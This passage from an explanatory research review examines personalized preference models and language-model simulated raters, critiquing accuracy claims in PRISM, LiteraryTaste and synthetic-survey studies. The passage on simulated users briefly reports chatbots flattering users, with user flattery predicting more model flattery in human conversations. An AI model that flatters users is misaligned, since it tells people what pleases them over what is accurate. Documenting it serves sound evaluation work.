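Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, above all in how they respond to answer length. On the researchers' scale, the average effect of length on ratings was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things being equal. But this evidence depends on the researchers' statistical model, and a second method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the difference for length.

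The median participant had only six conversations. The researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of that person's conversations, and the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. This does not mean that tastes were unstable, because the correlation for length was only 0.044 even in simulations with stable differences of the estimated size. A correlation of 0.5 would take about 65 conversations in each half, by the formula given earlier for the averages of two panels.

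A rough calculation suggests how much longer histories could improve accuracy. If predictions and ratings follow bell curves, an accuracy of 65.8% means that the pooled model explains about 23% of the variation in a person's ratings of answers to the same prompt. Knowing each person's true response to length would add 3 percentage points (0.17 squared) to that 23% and raise accuracy to about 67%. Knowing their true responses to the five features on which people differed most would instead add 7 points to the 23% and raise accuracy to about 68%.

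Both readings are therefore partly right for PRISM. Six conversations can recover only a small fraction of the available gain, but the whole gain from these features would be only two or three percentage points. It could be larger with other data or features. PRISM's 50-word limit restricted differences in length, and the features did not include humor or religious outlook, for example. The 21 models also varied greatly in quality, so many comparisons had a winner most people could agree on.

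A chatbot company could collect much longer histories from ordinary use, but people may not welcome this. On average, the returning PRISM participants rated the acceptability of using their full chat history at 64 out of 100, compared with 73 for learning from their ratings and 76 for following written instructions.

### Longer histories in LiteraryTaste

Creative writing is a promising area for studying individual taste. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 readers each chose the passage they preferred in 100 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long and included fiction, poetry and text by language models. Three readers judged each pair, and their average kappa was only 0.14, which is about 57% raw agreement if both passages are equally likely to be chosen.

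The researchers trained a model on 90 of a reader's choices, tested it on the other ten, and repeated this until every choice had been tested. They report an accuracy of 75.8%. A similar model trained to predict the majority choice of the three readers reached 67.7%, and they conclude that collective preferences are harder to model than personal ones.

However, the 75.8% is too high, because the researchers trained the model for ten passes through the data and kept whichever pass did best on the ten test pairs. The best of ten independent rounds of random guessing on ten pairs would average 74%. Successive passes resemble one another, so the real inflation is smaller, but there is no way to tell how much of the 75.8% is luck. The 67.7% also measures something different, agreement with a majority rather than with one reader.

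Two of the simpler models allow a fairer comparison. Logistic regression on one reader's 90 choices, which did not involve choosing between training passes, was right about 62% of the time. Another model used weights shared by all readers, adjusted slightly for each reader's answers to a survey about reading habits. It was also right 62% of the time for readers whose choices it was trained on, and 63% of the time for readers whose choices it had never received. Its training stopped when test results were best, but it was tested on hundreds of pairs, so luck could have raised its score far less.

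Ninety choices from one reader were thus about as useful as thousands from other people. The personal model must have learned some general taste, which it could have learned from any reader's choices. Testing each reader's model on the choices of others who judged the same pairs would show how much of what it learned was personal. A model that used shrinkage to combine a reader's own choices with other people's might also do better than a model based on either alone, but Chung and colleagues did not try this.

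Language models did worse when they had to infer a reader's preferences from five earlier choices, and were right 55% to 56% of the time. A written profile based on all 90 choices raised this to 61%, as did the reader's survey answers alone.

The readers also had a good deal in common. Only six of the 60 preferred passages by people to passages by language models. A clustering algorithm divided the readers into ten clusters, one of which was a single reader who was unusually fond of dialogue. But most readers had weak preferences and lay close together, with a few outliers whose preferences were stronger, so they look more like a continuum than separate groups. No reader judged a pair twice, so it is unclear how much of the low agreement came from readers' own inconsistency, which no personal model could predict.

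### Simulated raters

A researcher can ask a language model to play a person, instead of training a model on that person's choices to predict them. Kirk and colleagues repeated PRISM-X with GPT-4o in the role of each participant. GPT-4o received the person's demographic details, values and written wishes for an AI. In one version it ranked the four conversations the person had had, and in the other it held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those.

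The simulated rankings gave the four models almost the same overall strengths as the human rankings did, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because each is based on only four models. The version that ranked the human conversations put the pooled model ahead of the personal one, reversing the human result in the study's closest comparison.

The simulators did much worse on single judgements. GPT-4o picked the participant's favorite 40.1% of the time when given the human conversations and 32.3% of the time when it held its own. Random choice would give 25%. Both results are far below 68.8%, the rate at which participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite.

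Part of the problem was that GPT-4o favoured the first position. In the second version, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the model in the last position best 7.2% of the time, whereas the participants only slightly preferred the last position. Randomizing the order removed this bias from the overall ranking but not from the individual judgements.

The simulated users also behaved differently in conversation. They favored general subjects such as remote work and avoided abortion and immigration, which real participants raised. They were also far more flattering toward the chatbot, scoring 3.4 out of 10 compared with 1.2 for people. In human conversations, flattery by the user predicted more flattery by the model in the next turn, but in simulated ones it predicted less. A developer testing for flattery with these simulators could therefore miss how it builds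 up with real users. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that newer simulators are considerably more advanced.

Simulated survey respondents show a similar contrast between groups and individuals. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), who also reanalyzed PRISM, gave four language models people's demographic details and had the models answer questions from two large surveys. For comparison, the team built a lookup table that returned the most common answer among real people with similar demographics.

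On the American General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time and the best language model did no better. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the language models 17% to 28%. When the models gave a probability for each answer instead of a single answer, they came close to the overall distribution of American opinion. The largest models tested had the same weakness with individuals as the smaller ones. These results concern survey opinions, not judgements of AI outputs, but they show that a model can closely match a population and still predict its individual members poorly.

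### Dividing accuracy by self-consistency

People do not always give the same answer twice, so some researchers divide a simulator's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. The best-known example is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), in which Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model matched about 69% of their answers to the General Social Survey. The participants repeated about 81% of their answers two weeks later, so the model's normalized accuracy was 85%.

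This adjustment is reasonable in principle, since it would be unfair to expect a simulator to predict random changes of mind. But the ratio gives credit for guessing. The same calculation for PRISM-X shows how much:

| | Picked the participant's favorite | Divided by self-consistency | Share of the gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, given the human conversations | 40.1% | 58% | 34% |
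| GPT-4o, with its own conversations | 32.3% | 47% | 17% |
| Random choice | 25.0% | 36% | 0% |

The last column subtracts the 25% expected by chance from both numbers before dividing. Even this overstates the simulators' performance. Based on the odds that Kirk and colleagues report for the final rankings, always naming the personally fine-tuned model would have been right about 33% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o with its own conversations.

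A simple baseline also does well on surveys. If people repeat 81% of their answers, the lookup table's 58.9% accuracy becomes 73% when normalized. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison with Park and colleagues' 85% is rough, but the interviews probably added much less than the 85% alone would suggest.

The ratio of a simulator's accuracy to people's self-consistency rises when people are less consistent. A simulator that is right 60% of the time scores 67% if people repeat 90% of their answers, but 92% if they repeat only 65%. A researcher could therefore raise the score by choosing vaguer questions. The ratio can also exceed 100%, because the accuracy ceiling is usually higher than self-consistency. The two rates also have to come from comparable tests. The 68.8% self-consistency in PRISM-X comes from comparing ratings with rankings from the same sitting, while Park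 and colleagues' 81% comes from repeating a survey after two weeks, so ratios from the two studies do not measure the same thing.

Two simulators with the same ratio can make very different errors. Random errors largely cancel out over many people, but Chen and colleagues found that their language models consistently exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. When the researchers used the simulated answers to find which group held an attitude most strongly, they got the wrong group at least half the time.
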